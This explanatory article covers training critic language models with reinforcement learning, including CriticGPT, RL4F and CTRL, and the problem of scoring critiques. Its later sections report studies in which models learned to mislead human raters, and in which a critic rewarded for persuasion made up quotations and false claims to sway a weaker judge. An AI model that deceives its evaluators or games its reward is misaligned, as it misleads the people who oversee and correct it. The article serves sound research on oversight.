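# Training language models to write critiques with reinforcement learning, and judging whether a critique is good

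## What a critic model does and why its critiques are hard to score

A critic model, or critic, is a language model that reads a question and an answer to it and writes a critique, a text that points out problems in the answer and often suggests fixes. A critique may end in a verdict, an overall judgement that the answer is correct or incorrect. The answer usually comes from another language model, the generator, but a person may have written it, and one model can be both generator and critic. Developers can train a critic to imitate critiques that people have written. They can also use reinforcement learning, in which the critic writes critiques, each critique receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A program can score an arithmetic answer by comparing it with the correct number, but critiques are harder to score because no single correct critique exists.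 Researchers who train critics with reinforcement learning therefore have to choose another way to score them.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-4 to review code written by ChatGPT. As is usual for critic models, it takes a question and an answer and returns short quotations from the answer, each with a comment on what is wrong there. In its standard configuration, it comments on about four passages per answer.

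A critique has three main uses. A human reviewer can read it alongside the answer and decide which complaints are valid. A generator can use it to write a revision, a new answer that takes the complaints into account. A program can keep only a number from it, for instance from the verdict, and use that number to rank several answers or as a reward for training the generator. The harm a mistake does depends on the use. A false complaint wastes some of a reviewer's time, but a generator that follows it may make a correct answer wrong.

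### Why people want help with checking

Interest in critics comes largely from a worry that people miss mistakes when they judge chat assistants' answers during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which answers they would rate highly, and the assistant trains against that prediction. This works only to the extent that people notice what is wrong with the answers. OpenAI wrote in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), its announcement of CriticGPT, that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its mistakes become subtler and harder for these people to spot. Training then rewards answers that look right, whether or not they are. McAleese and colleagues went further and argued that typical people could already no longer evaluate language models' output consistently without help.

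A user study from outside the laboratories that build critics gives this some support. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 participants security-related programming tasks and gave 33 of them an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model. On a task about restricting file access, 12% of those with the assistant wrote a secure solution, against 29% of those without. The groups were small, and after controlling for experience, the difference could easily have been due to chance. The findings on trust are more relevant to oversight. On every task, participants with the assistant were, on average, more confident that their answers were secure than the control group was. On the file-access task, assistant users who wrote insecure code trusted the assistant far more than those who wrote secure code.

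The case for critics rests on the premise that judging a critique is easier than judging the answer. For example, confirming a bug in a program usually takes less skill than finding it. But the premise can fail. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, who trained the first critics in this line of work at OpenAI, gave an example in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). If the question is how to solve climate change, a critique of the answer may depend on a complex economic question that the reader cannot settle.

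### The starting point: supervised critics for summaries

Saunders and colleagues worked with summaries of one aspect of a passage, such as the setting of a story. They trained a model purely by imitation of examples that paid labelers wrote. It learned several tasks at once: writing a summary, saying whether a summary contained flaws, critiquing it, saying whether a critique was valid and helpful, and revising the summary in response to a critique. In one example, a summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, the critique points out that the setting is a video game, and the revised summary names Minecraft.

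The main experiment tested whether the critiques helped people find flaws in summaries. Labelers were asked to list every flaw they could find, some without help and some with up to eight of the model's critiques on screen. Those with critiques found about 50% more flaws. When the model had written the summary, unaided labelers found something to criticise in 54% of cases and gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 7, compared with 78% and 4.9 for labelers with critiques. Most of the additional flaws were minor, though labelers with critiques also found more of the serious ones.

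Labelers who see eight critiques may make more complaints without judging better, because they may accept some false critiques. So the experiment included summaries that a labeler had written to mislead, each with a hidden flaw known to its writer. Labelers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. The labelers who wrote these summaries also judged whether each new complaint was valid, and the valid share hardly changed (73% without critiques, 71% with them). The increase in hidden flaws found is the paper's firmest result, because it rests on errors that somebody knew about beforehand. Researchers now often call such an error a reference flaw.

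The evidence that critiques improve revisions was weaker. Revisions written with a critique beat those written without one only when the model first generated several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. When the model wrote eight revisions without a critique and kept the best, the result was as good or perhaps better.

Saunders and colleagues also compared a model's ability to criticise with its abilities to generate and discriminate, measuring all three by the quality of the resulting answers. The generation score is the average quality of one answer. For discrimination and critique, the model writes two answers, and the score is the quality of the one selected. In discrimination, the model's own yes-or-no judgement of flaws determines the selection. In critique, the model writes a critique of each answer, a person judges how valid and severe each critique is, and the answer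 with the less damaging critique is selected. If selection by discrimination gives better answers than selection by critique, the model has some information about quality that its critiques do not convey.

They found such a gap for summaries and for a logic puzzle, and the reverse for six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions. For summaries, the gap did not shrink as models grew. They interpreted the gap as a sign that models have relevant knowledge they do not put into words as critiques. That may be right, but they also offered another explanation: a discriminator could recognise a labeler's writing style and guess that this labeler makes more mistakes, without detecting any particular mistake. A critic can also catch mistakes that a discriminator misses. McAleese and colleagues later trained discriminators to tell whether someone had planted a bug in a program. On the tenth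 of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, their critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

### Reinforcement learning in outline

Imitation has a limit that Saunders and colleagues named themselves: their model was unlikely to write a critique that no labeler would have written. Reinforcement learning removes this limit, because the critic learns from the scores of its own attempts. Most of the methods in use are policy gradient methods, "policy" being the term for the model under training. For each question and answer the critic writes several critiques, each receives a reward, and an update to the model raises the probability of those that scored above a baseline and lowers the probability of the rest. With the technical refinements left out, the update increases

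$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\log \pi_\theta(c_i \mid x)\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right), \qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Here *x* is the question with its answer, *c*₁ to *c*_G are the sampled critiques, *r*ᵢ is the reward of critique *i*, and π_θ(*c*ᵢ | *x*) is the probability that the critic writes that critique. The advantage *A*ᵢ is how far a critique's reward is above or below the group's average, in standard deviations. Suppose four critiques receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If all four receive the same reward, none is better than average and the critic learns nothing from that example. A reward that seems sensible is therefore of little use if it rarely differs between critiques of the same answer.

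The last term is the KL penalty, named after Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It grows as the critic moves away from a reference model, normally the model before this training, and β sets its weight. Developers include the penalty because the reward only approximates what they want, and a model that drifts far enough can find bad outputs that score well, a problem called reward hacking. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent work omits the penalty.

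The advantage formula above comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, with 64 sampled outputs per question and a β of 0.04. The older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network, the value network, which learns to predict at each point in the text how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the reward obtained minus that prediction, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. PPO also clips its updates, so changing an output's probability beyond a set distance brings no further gain. This technique comes from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), and GRPO keeps it. The older literature calls the value network a "critic", but it doesn't write critiques and is unrelated to critic models.

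GRPO saves the memory and computation that a value network needs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that, on mathematics problems, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO but came close to it after careful tuning, so the choice between them seems mostly practical. However, *Learning Without Critics?* (2025), a study of GRPO in classical test environments, finds that the group average cannot assign credit to parts of an episode. In *DeepSeekMath*'s basic version, every token of an output receives the same advantage. If a critique contains one important discovery and two exaggerations and scores above average, the update makes the exaggerations more likely along with the discovery. *DeepSeekMath* also has a version that scores each reasoning step separately, but a critic's developers could use it only if they had a way to score each claim.

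### One critique, several grades

A critique that McAleese and colleagues printed in full shows how hard critiques are to score. The task, taken from Perry and colleagues, is to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". GPT-4's solution converts the path to an absolute one with `abspath()`, then uses `startswith()` to check whether the resulting string begins with "/safedir".

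CriticGPT attached three comments. The most important one calls the `startswith()` check insecure because users could get round it with symbolic links (directory entries that point to a file elsewhere) or similarly named directories. It recommends `commonpath()` "or a more robust method of path containment". Another criticizes the program for opening files only for reading, and the remaining one criticizes it for printing error details and catching errors too broadly. The critique ends with the statement that "these issues must be addressed". According to the paper's caption, CriticGPT caught a security vulnerability but overstated the other issues.

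The vulnerability is real because the string "/safedir-old/keys.txt" begins with "/safedir", so the program opens a file it should refuse. The recommended repair fixes this by using `commonpath()`, which compares whole directory names. The current Python manual, in Debian's *os.path.rst*, also warns that character-by-character matching is insecure for finding a common path prefix and points to `commonpath()`. However, the repair does not handle symbolic links. The Python documentation's *os.path* page describes `abspath()` as normalising the path string. `realpath()` replaces a link with its real target, but the critique does not mention it. Four requests show the difference.

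| Requested path | Original program | With `commonpath()` | With `realpath()` and `commonpath()` |
|---|---|---|---|
| /safedir/notes.txt | opens it | opens it | opens it |
| /safedir/../etc/passwd | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| /safedir-old/keys.txt | opens it (wrong) | refuses | refuses |
| /safedir/link, where "link" points to /etc/passwd | opens it (wrong) | opens it (wrong) | refuses |

So the comment names two ways to break in, and its specific fix closes one of them. Is it a good critique?

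The critique's accuracy is mixed. Its point about the path check is correct. The complaint about reading is a nitpick, a true remark too small to matter, because the task never mentioned writing. The same comment warns against opening files "without a specific mode", but the program does specify one, so this part is a hallucinated problem, one that the critique asserts but the answer does not have. The remark about error messages is fair but minor in a function this short.

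The critique has good coverage if the path check is the only flaw that counts. But the program has at least one more flaw, which no comment mentions. When the file does not exist, the function prints "File not found." and returns nothing, and the sample code below it then prints "File accessed successfully."

The precision of a critique is the share of its claims that are true, and its recall is the share of the answer's real problems that it names. McAleese and colleagues use both ideas informally, and benchmarks have since built formal metrics on them. Both are hard to compute here. If each comment counts as one claim, precision is 1/3 when a comment must get the severity right to count as true, and 1 when it only has to be partly true. Recall is perfect if the list of real problems contains only the path check, and lower if it also includes the missing-file bug. Nobody can be sure that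 such a list is complete.

Precision and recall also don't measure whether a critique reflects the severity of each problem. The path check defeats the function's purpose, while the other complaints are about taste or tidiness, but the closing line presents them all as equally serious. A critique that listed the same claims in order of importance would be more useful to a reader but would get the same scores.

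How useful the fix is depends on who reads it. Perry and colleagues called a solution secure only if it blocked both ".." in paths and symbolic links, and "partially secure" if it blocked one of the two. A programmer who adopted only `commonpath()` would still have a partially secure program. A more expert one might take the phrase about a more robust method as a hint to use `realpath()`.

Human raters can't reliably settle such cases by overall impression. Saunders and colleagues found that two raters agreed on which of two critiques was more helpful only about 75% of the time, no more often than they agreed about the summaries themselves. They also warned that a misleading critique of a good answer may be indistinguishable from a good critique of a poor one. Another of CriticGPT's published critiques, on an encryption program, includes at least one hallucinated bug, according to its caption,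 and a rater would need to know the cryptography library to tell which comments are wrong.

### Four substitutes for an answer key

Some narrow tasks do have a known correct critique. Saunders and colleagues trained critics on addition, where the critique had to name a wrong digit and give the right one, so a short program could check it. Critiques of code, essays or proofs are more open-ended, and researchers have scored them in four other ways.

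One way to score critiques is by human preference. People compare several critiques of the same answer, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the critic is trained against that reward model, as CriticGPT was. The ratings can reflect everything discussed above, including severity and tone, but only as far as the raters notice it. A rater who does not know that `abspath()` doesn't resolve symbolic links will give the "/safedir" critique full credit for its fix.

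A critique can also be scored by whether it leads to a successful revision. A generator rewrites the answer after reading the critique, and the critic earns a reward if the new answer passes a test. No person has to read the critique, so this is easy to do wherever tests exist. But the score also depends on the tests and the generator. The "/safedir" critique succeeds if the tests cover only look-alike directories. If they also cover symbolic links, it fails unless the generator happens to use `realpath()`. If the generator does, the critic is rewarded for a fix that its critique did not mention.

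A simpler reward depends only on whether the critic's verdict is correct, which developers can check if they know whether the answer is right. The "/safedir" program is unsafe, so any critique that ends in "incorrect" earns the reward, including one that rejects the program solely because it opens files for reading.

The remaining option is for a person or another model to check each claim in the critique and decide which complaints hold, which some researchers call a meta-critique. This would give credit for the path check and take some away for the hallucinated problem about file modes, which none of the other rewards does directly. It takes more work, and it needs a checker who can be trusted on the points where the critic might be wrong. It also covers only what the critique contains, so a critic that made one trivial true remark about the "/safedir" program would pass unless the checker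 also had a list of the flaws the critic should have found.

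## Rewarding critiques that people prefer

McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT in 2024 with RLHF, as OpenAI had trained ChatGPT, but contractors rated critiques instead of answers. The models belong to the GPT-4 family and are now several generations old. The researchers' data collection method is still of interest because it addresses a problem that all preference rewards share. A person comparing two critiques of a program may not know what is wrong with the program.

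### How contractors produced the ratings

The questions and answers came from the data OpenAI was using to train ChatGPT. The team kept answers in which at least half the lines were Python and used only the largest block of code from each. For most training examples, a contractor then edited the code to insert subtle bugs, a step that McAleese and colleagues call tampering. The contractor then described each bug as if they had caught it in code review, so every altered program had at least one described bug to serve as a reference.

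Contractors also had access to a critic to help them avoid bugs that were too easy to find. The team asked them to check that the critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. It did not enforce this strictly, but found that the practice made the bugs noticeably subtler for both researchers and critics. The team updated the contractors' critic twice during collection, so some bugs were tested against ChatGPT and others against an early CriticGPT.

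The rule admits even bugs that the critic usually finds. A critic that finds a certain bug 80% of the time has about a one-in-two chance of missing it at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49). This doesn't hurt training, because when the critic finds a bug only some of the time, its critiques clearly differ in quality.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code. Models had written three of them, and the fourth, the "gold critique", consisted of the contractor's own bug descriptions. The contractor answered these questions about each critique on a scale from 1 to 7:

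- Did it point out the inserted bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problems?
- Did it contain a nitpick?
- Did it contain a "fake problem", meaning a hallucinated one?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, relative to the other critiques?

The separate questions measure qualities that a single rating would combine, such as finding a serious bug and making no false claims. For the overall rating, contractors were instructed to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks. The reward model was trained to predict only this overall rating, so each contractor decided how much a false claim should count against finding a real bug.

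The paper's token counts work out to roughly 7,300 gold critiques. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as ChatGPT's and was trained on all the critique comparisons, plus as much ordinary ChatGPT preference data as the compute budget allowed. PPO then trained the critic on prompts that asked for a critique. By default, CriticGPT also uses a search procedure that samples many critiques and picks one based on its reward-model score and number of comments.

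### Why the bugs had to be known

McAleese and colleagues expected several problems with collecting ratings on ordinary ChatGPT answers instead of tampered ones. Raters might be unable to check an obscure claim or might not notice an important bug that every critique had missed. Style would also influence their preferences. Many answers would contain no severe bug, so comparing critiques of them would teach the critic little about finding one.

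Inserting a bug makes critiques easier to judge because the rater already knows what the bug is. In the "/safedir" program, for example, a user can get round the path check with a similarly named directory. A rater who didn't know about this weakness would have to trust a critique that pointed it out. But a rater who had inserted the bug, by replacing `commonpath()` with `startswith()`, could easily tell which critiques had found it, even without being good at finding such bugs. Saunders and colleagues had already used deliberately hidden flaws to test whether critiques helped people, while CriticGPT's developers used them to produce the training data.

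The contractors' agreement rates support this reasoning. They agreed much more often on whether a critique named the reference bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better, particularly for poorly rated code drawn at random from ChatGPT's training data. Agreement on the better critique rose significantly when the code contained an inserted bug and the contractors had a description of it. A reward model can't learn much from a ranking that another contractor would reverse.

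The team also trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of unmodified code. These critics did far worse on both inserted bugs and bugs that ChatGPT had produced by itself. However, GPT-4 rated their critiques, using the same questions as the contractors, and the paper presents no human evaluation of these critics. McAleese and colleagues suspect that low agreement between raters led to a worse reward model. That is plausible, but the critics may also have done worse because unmodified code gave them fewer serious bugs to find. The experiment is good evidence for training on inserted bugs, but it doesn't separate these two explanations.

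When the same contractor inserted a bug and rated the critiques, they typically rated their own gold critique higher than independent raters did, though they sometimes admitted that a model's critique was more helpful or comprehensive. To avoid this bias in the final evaluation, the team made sure nobody rated their own work.

### What the training achieved

The evaluation used two sets of programs, one with new inserted bugs and one with naturally occurring bugs, which were ChatGPT's own mistakes that an earlier rater had noticed and described. Raters saw four critiques side by side, along with the description of the known bug, without knowing who or what had written each critique.

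On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human-written one 62.8% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. They preferred it to a critique by ChatGPT, prompted to act as a critic, 62.7% of the time. On inserted bugs, they preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

CriticGPT also caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors who wrote the human critiques. The contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, took a median of about 50 minutes per program, and could run the code and consult reference manuals. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to contractors making fewer comments, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and to the difficulty of some bugs. They note that some people could surely beat the models, and that they had compared the models with the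 contractors OpenAI employed.

Prompted ChatGPT also beat these contractors, so CriticGPT's win over them isn't much evidence for the training method. Comparing CriticGPT with ChatGPT is more informative. The team trained critics from models of several sizes and measured how often each missed an inserted bug. Larger models missed fewer, with or without the training. By extending ChatGPT's trend line, the team estimated that a model without the training would need about 30 times more pre-training compute to match CriticGPT when CriticGPT doesn't use its search procedure.

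McAleese and colleagues call this extrapolation naive, and it applies only to inserted bugs, the kind CriticGPT was trained on. On naturally occurring bugs, CriticGPT without search could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT, though the production version of ChatGPT had received considerably more training data and compute than CriticGPT. The estimate is best read as a sign that the gain on inserted bugs was large.

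The preference figures call for more caution than the bug counts, because whether a critique names a particular bug depends much less on taste. The evaluation raters came from the same pool as the contractors whose ratings had trained the reward model, so CriticGPT had already been trained to satisfy that group's preferences. McAleese and colleagues also warn that style affects preference rates and may make a model look better than it is.

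### Whether people judge better with a critique

OpenAI wanted critics to catch bugs so that people would choose the better of two answers more reliably. The team tested this directly in one experiment with programming-contest problems. These problems come with test suites, so a program's correctness does not depend on anyone's opinion. The team sampled ChatGPT many times on each problem to find one solution that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors then had 20 minutes to pick the passing solution without running any code. Some also saw a critique of each solution.

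The critiques did not significantly help. McAleese and colleagues suspect the cause was an imbalance in computation. ChatGPT needed many attempts to solve problems hard enough to challenge the contractors, whereas the critic had a single attempt at each critique and could not spot the bugs. The critic was also an early version without the search procedure, and the team did not study whether more computation would have helped it.

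A later experiment with model judges suggests the same. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a critic reliably helped a weaker judge only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's position as a claim to verify. The contest critic probably didn't meet the first condition, so the negative result doesn't show that good critiques are useless to people. Still, success on inserted bugs did not extend to a task on which people badly needed help.

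The rest of the case for CriticGPT depends on the assumption, which the team did not test, that catching more bugs leads to better training labels and so to a better assistant. Testing it would have meant running all of RLHF with and without critiques and comparing the resulting models, which was too expensive. McAleese and colleagues note that the assumption could be false because a critic may remove some human biases from the labels and introduce new ones. If thousands of raters read critiques from one model, they may all make the same mistake, and a reward model learns a consistent mistake more readily than scattered ones. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that trainers sometimes mislabelled answers after reading about a hallucinated problem in a critique.

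CriticGPT did not become a working product. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that it "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice" because OpenAI had designed it for simpler tasks. Their newer reviewer, which OpenAI trained as part of its GPT-5 coding models, can read a whole code repository and run programs. Inside OpenAI, programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This is a more demanding measure than a rating because a programmer has to do work in response to the comment. But people also act on wrong advice when it convinces them, and Trębacz and colleagues name over-reliance as a serious risk.

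### Persuasive critiques and true ones

The main objection to preference rewards is that they train a critic to sound right whether or not it is, because a rater who can't check a complaint has to go by how it sounds. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities that make this objection more precise: the true quality of an output, which perhaps only experts with unlimited time can establish; the rating an ordinary person gives under time pressure; and the reward model's prediction of that rating. Training directly raises only the prediction, which can rise without either of the others rising.

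Reward models' preferences can differ from those of the people whose preferences they are trained to predict. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how models, including reward models, and people responded to superficial features such as length, structure, jargon and vagueness. The models preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the longer one 60.1% of the time. Across all the features, they disagreed with the majority of people in 39.4% of evaluations. The study used ordinary answers rather than critiques, but CriticGPT's reward model was trained partly on ratings of ordinary answers. A critic trained against a reward model with such biases could earn a higher score for using jargon that human raters dislike.

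Training that also fools the raters is worse, because then nobody notices. Wen and colleagues tested for this by training one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then had 3 minutes to judge the output for a story question and 10 for a program. Correctness barely improved with training, but approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the experiment. The share of wrong story answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For wrong programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained question-answering model invented evidence that people found more convincing than what the untrained model invented. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the few simple tests people thought to run.

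These experiments had serious faults, so they support the objection less strongly than they appear to. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models for story questions were never given the stories. They could reward an argument for sounding good but couldn't check whether it was true. The model under training was given only the first part of each story, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. Such a model can't learn to answer correctly, so it can learn little except how to persuade.

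Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three experiments with complete stories and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness. When they cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original effect did not return, which suggests that the effect was fragile even with cut stories. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming experiment, where they also found shortened inputs. They also do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

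The two papers suggest that the effect of training depends largely on whether the source of the reward can check the claim. Wen and colleagues' raters accepted more false answers from the trained models. But those models had trained under rewards that barely distinguished false answers from true ones, so we can't assume the effect would be the same size in a better-designed system.

Other studies show that models can persuade people even without such training. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) had GPT-4o write arguments for and against answers and found that they changed how plausible people judged the answers to be. An argument against an answer is close to a critique. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which assistants argued for true or false answers in conversation with people who received no feedback. The assistants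 succeeded 81% of the time when the answer was true and 48% when it was false. True answers had a considerable advantage, but arguing for false ones worked often enough to earn a critic plenty of reward. Feedback made people more careful. When they received it, along with hints instead of a conversation, their reliance on unhelpful hints fell from 29% to 4% over the trials, while their reliance on helpful ones hardly changed.

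*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) is the best source for an example of a critic rewarded only for persuasion. One model was trained to play both generator and critic on mathematics problems. A weaker language model, rather than a person, judged whether the generator's answer was correct, and this judge was not trained further. The generator's reward was the share of the judge's votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the rest. The critic therefore gained by convincing the judge that an answer was wrong, even if it was right.

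In early trials without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. With a 150-word limit, the critic often pointed out steps that the generator had skipped, but it also objected to ambiguities in the problem's wording. Early in training, it often agreed that an answer was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and restricting it to fewer than fifty words, the critic began to use bold type and capitals for emphasis. It also made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims.

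Even so, a generator trained with a word-limited critic did better than one trained against the standard judge alone. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up as training went on, while the other generator's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. A critic that sometimes misleads the judge can still be useful if the generator would mislead the judge more without it.

In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, so it had to defend correct answers and refute wrong ones. The critic improved slowly, although the same model quickly learned to classify the answers as correct or wrong when that was its only task. Recognizing a wrong answer and convincing a judge that it is wrong seem to be separate skills, at least when the judge's verdicts are as noisy and hard to change as they were here.

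CriticGPT's reward was less one-sided, because its raters were told to penalise false claims and nitpicks. They reported fewer of both from CriticGPT than from ChatGPT, which is evidence against the idea that preference training always produces a critic that makes false claims convincingly. But CriticGPT could still have learned to make false claims that raters failed to recognise, since the same kind of raters counted the false claims.

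### How far a known bug anchors the rating

A natural reply to the objection is that CriticGPT's raters had inserted the bug themselves, so confident writing couldn't persuade them that a critique had found it when it hadn't. They were in a better position than Wen and colleagues' raters, who had to decide within minutes whether an unfamiliar answer was correct. Raters agreed with each other more on programs with an inserted bug, which suggests that they used this knowledge. I think raters can check critiques this way without being experts at finding bugs, as long as they know how to make them.

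The rater can use the contractor's description of the inserted bug to check only the comment about that bug. The other comments may concern library behaviour or security practices that the contractor doesn't know well, so the rater must again judge them by how convincing they sound. A critique that names the inserted bug and adds two plausible but false complaints could still receive the highest rating of the four.

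The anchor also influences the critic only through the reward model. The search procedure uses that model to score critiques of programs for which nobody has described a bug. The model must therefore learn from the contractors' rankings to recognise a critique that finds a bug in new code. Where it can't verify a claim, it may rely on features that good critiques happened to share, such as a confident tone or the name of a specific function.

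Developers could tie the reward more closely to known flaws by leaving out the overall rating and counting how many of those flaws a critique names. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar attempt, in which researchers rewarded a model according to how many of the points in human-written critiques its own critiques covered. The model learned to produce too many critiques, which raised its reward but lowered its performance on benchmarks. The researchers then switched to a score that combines recall with precision, but late in training the model began repeating identical critiques, and they had to add an explicit check for repetition.

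CriticGPT, by contrast, made fewer comments than ChatGPT, averaging two to five per program across the team's search settings, compared with four to seven. Its raters were instructed to value concision, and a long list of complaints could lower a critique's ranking even if it included the inserted bug. The part of the reward that discouraged padding was the overall rating, which is also the part most open to persuasion.

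## Rewarding critiques that lead to a better revision

A preference reward depends on a reader's opinion of the critique. If the reward instead depends on whether the revision succeeds, persuasive wording raises it only when it leads to a better answer. Developers freeze the generator so that training changes only the critic. A program checks each revision, for instance by running unit tests.

The developers only need to send text to the frozen generator and read its output. The generator can therefore be a commercial model whose parameters they cannot access, and it can be much larger than the critic.

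### The first critics trained this way

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023), in *RL4F*, trained a critic with 770 million parameters to help GPT-3, a model more than 200 times its size. The tasks were sorting words alphabetically, planning everyday activities and summarising passages. They first trained the critic to imitate example critiques, then trained it with PPO. The critic's reward was the similarity between GPT-3's revision and a reference answer, measured by word overlap for plans and summaries and by edit distance for sorted lists.

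The sorting task shows why such experiments need controls. GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly at the first attempt. Critiques from the imitation-trained critic lowered that to 38.9%, apparently because the critic had learned from artificial errors unlike GPT-3's own. After reinforcement learning, the figure rose to 66.1%. But Akyürek and colleagues got 65.9% by giving GPT-3 the same message every time, "Improve the answer." So on this task, reinforcement learning mainly stopped the critic from making GPT-3's answers worse. Better critiques could have helped more, since accurate ones raised the figure to 75.9%.

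The trained critic had a clearer lead over the fixed message in planning, where single-word overlap with the reference was 22.1 with the critic, 15.8 with the fixed message and 40.7 with human-written critiques. For summaries, the critic led by only about one or two points. When the process was repeated on the sorting task, the critic led to up to seven more corrections, while the fixed message brought no improvement and sometimes made GPT-3 scramble a list that was already in order.

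*Retroformer* (Yao, Heinecke and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to agents, which are models that take a series of actions, such as searching Wikipedia. After a failed attempt, a smaller model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and the agent tries again with the reflection in its prompt. The reflection's score is the second attempt's result minus the first's. The smaller model has an easier task than most critics because it is told that the attempt failed and only has to explain why.

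Yao and colleagues ran the agent at temperature zero, so the model always chose its most probable next word. Any difference between the first and second attempts should then come from the reflection rather than random sampling. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't show that the agent used the reflection's content, since even an irrelevant reflection changes the prompt and may change the result.

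With GPT-3 as the agent and four retries, reflections from a trained model raised success on 100 search questions to 54%, compared with 50% for reflections from an untrained model. Success was 100% compared with 84% on simulated household tasks, and 36% compared with 35% on a shopping task. Yao and colleagues concluded that verbal feedback is probably not the best method for the shopping task, because the agent needs to explore more and search more precisely.

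### How CTRL trains a critic of code

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, developed the method for programming problems under the name CTRL. The generator and the critic both start from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Each critique contains an analysis of the program, suggestions for improving it and a verdict. The training problems come with unit tests, but the critic does not see the test results. Its objective is to maximise

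$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{c}\pi_\theta(c\mid x)\sum_{y}\rho(y\mid x,c)\,R(y)\right]$$

Here *x* is a problem together with the generator's first program, and π_θ(*c* | *x*) is the probability that the critic writes critique *c*. The frozen generator writes revision *y* with probability ρ(*y* | *x*, *c*), and *R*(*y*) is 1 if the revision passes every test and 0 otherwise. The formula has no term for whether the critique is true.

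Training on this objective from the start would be slow, because an untrained critic rarely earns a reward. On CodeContests, a benchmark of difficult competition problems, the generator's first programs were correct 7.88% of the time, and revising them using the same model's critiques raised this only to 8.36%. When the model could see the test results while writing its critiques, the figure rose to 11.76%. Giving the generator the raw test results instead of a critique achieved only 8.97%, so the model's explanation of a failure helped more than the results alone.

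Xie and colleagues used this ability to produce examples for a supervised stage. They ran each first program and turned the outcome into a hint for the critic. If the program passed, they recommended short, positive feedback, and if it failed completely, they recommended asking for a fresh start. If it failed in part, they provided a test input with the expected and actual outputs, and if it crashed, they quoted the code and the error. The model used the hint to write a critique but was told not to mention it, and the team discarded critiques that did. They then trained the critic to write the same critiques from the problem and program alone.

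This stage improved the critic's verdicts but not the revisions. The verdicts' F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is averaged over correct and incorrect programs, rose from 61.19 to 68.55. But 8.36% of programs were correct after revision, the same as with the untrained critic, because the generator repaired more programs but also broke more. This is probably because the example critiques came from a writer who knew the test results, so the critic learned to sound equally certain without knowing them.

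### Why the reward is noisy

In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward depends on both the critique sampled from the critic and the revision the generator then samples. Suppose one critique gives the generator a 30% chance of passing the tests and another gives it 10%. With one revision each, the better critique scores higher only 27% of the time (0.3 × 0.9), the worse one scores higher 7% of the time (0.1 × 0.7), and they tie the other 66% of the time. The critic needs many comparisons to learn which critique is better.

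Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, whose value network had to predict from an unfinished critique whether a program not yet written would pass. The predictions were unstable, which they attribute to critique quality depending on several things at once, such as accuracy and completeness. This makes it hard to link the reward to a particular part of the text. PPO had worked for Akyürek and colleagues, but their similarity scores could reflect a slight improvement, whereas CTRL rewards a critique only if the revised program passes.

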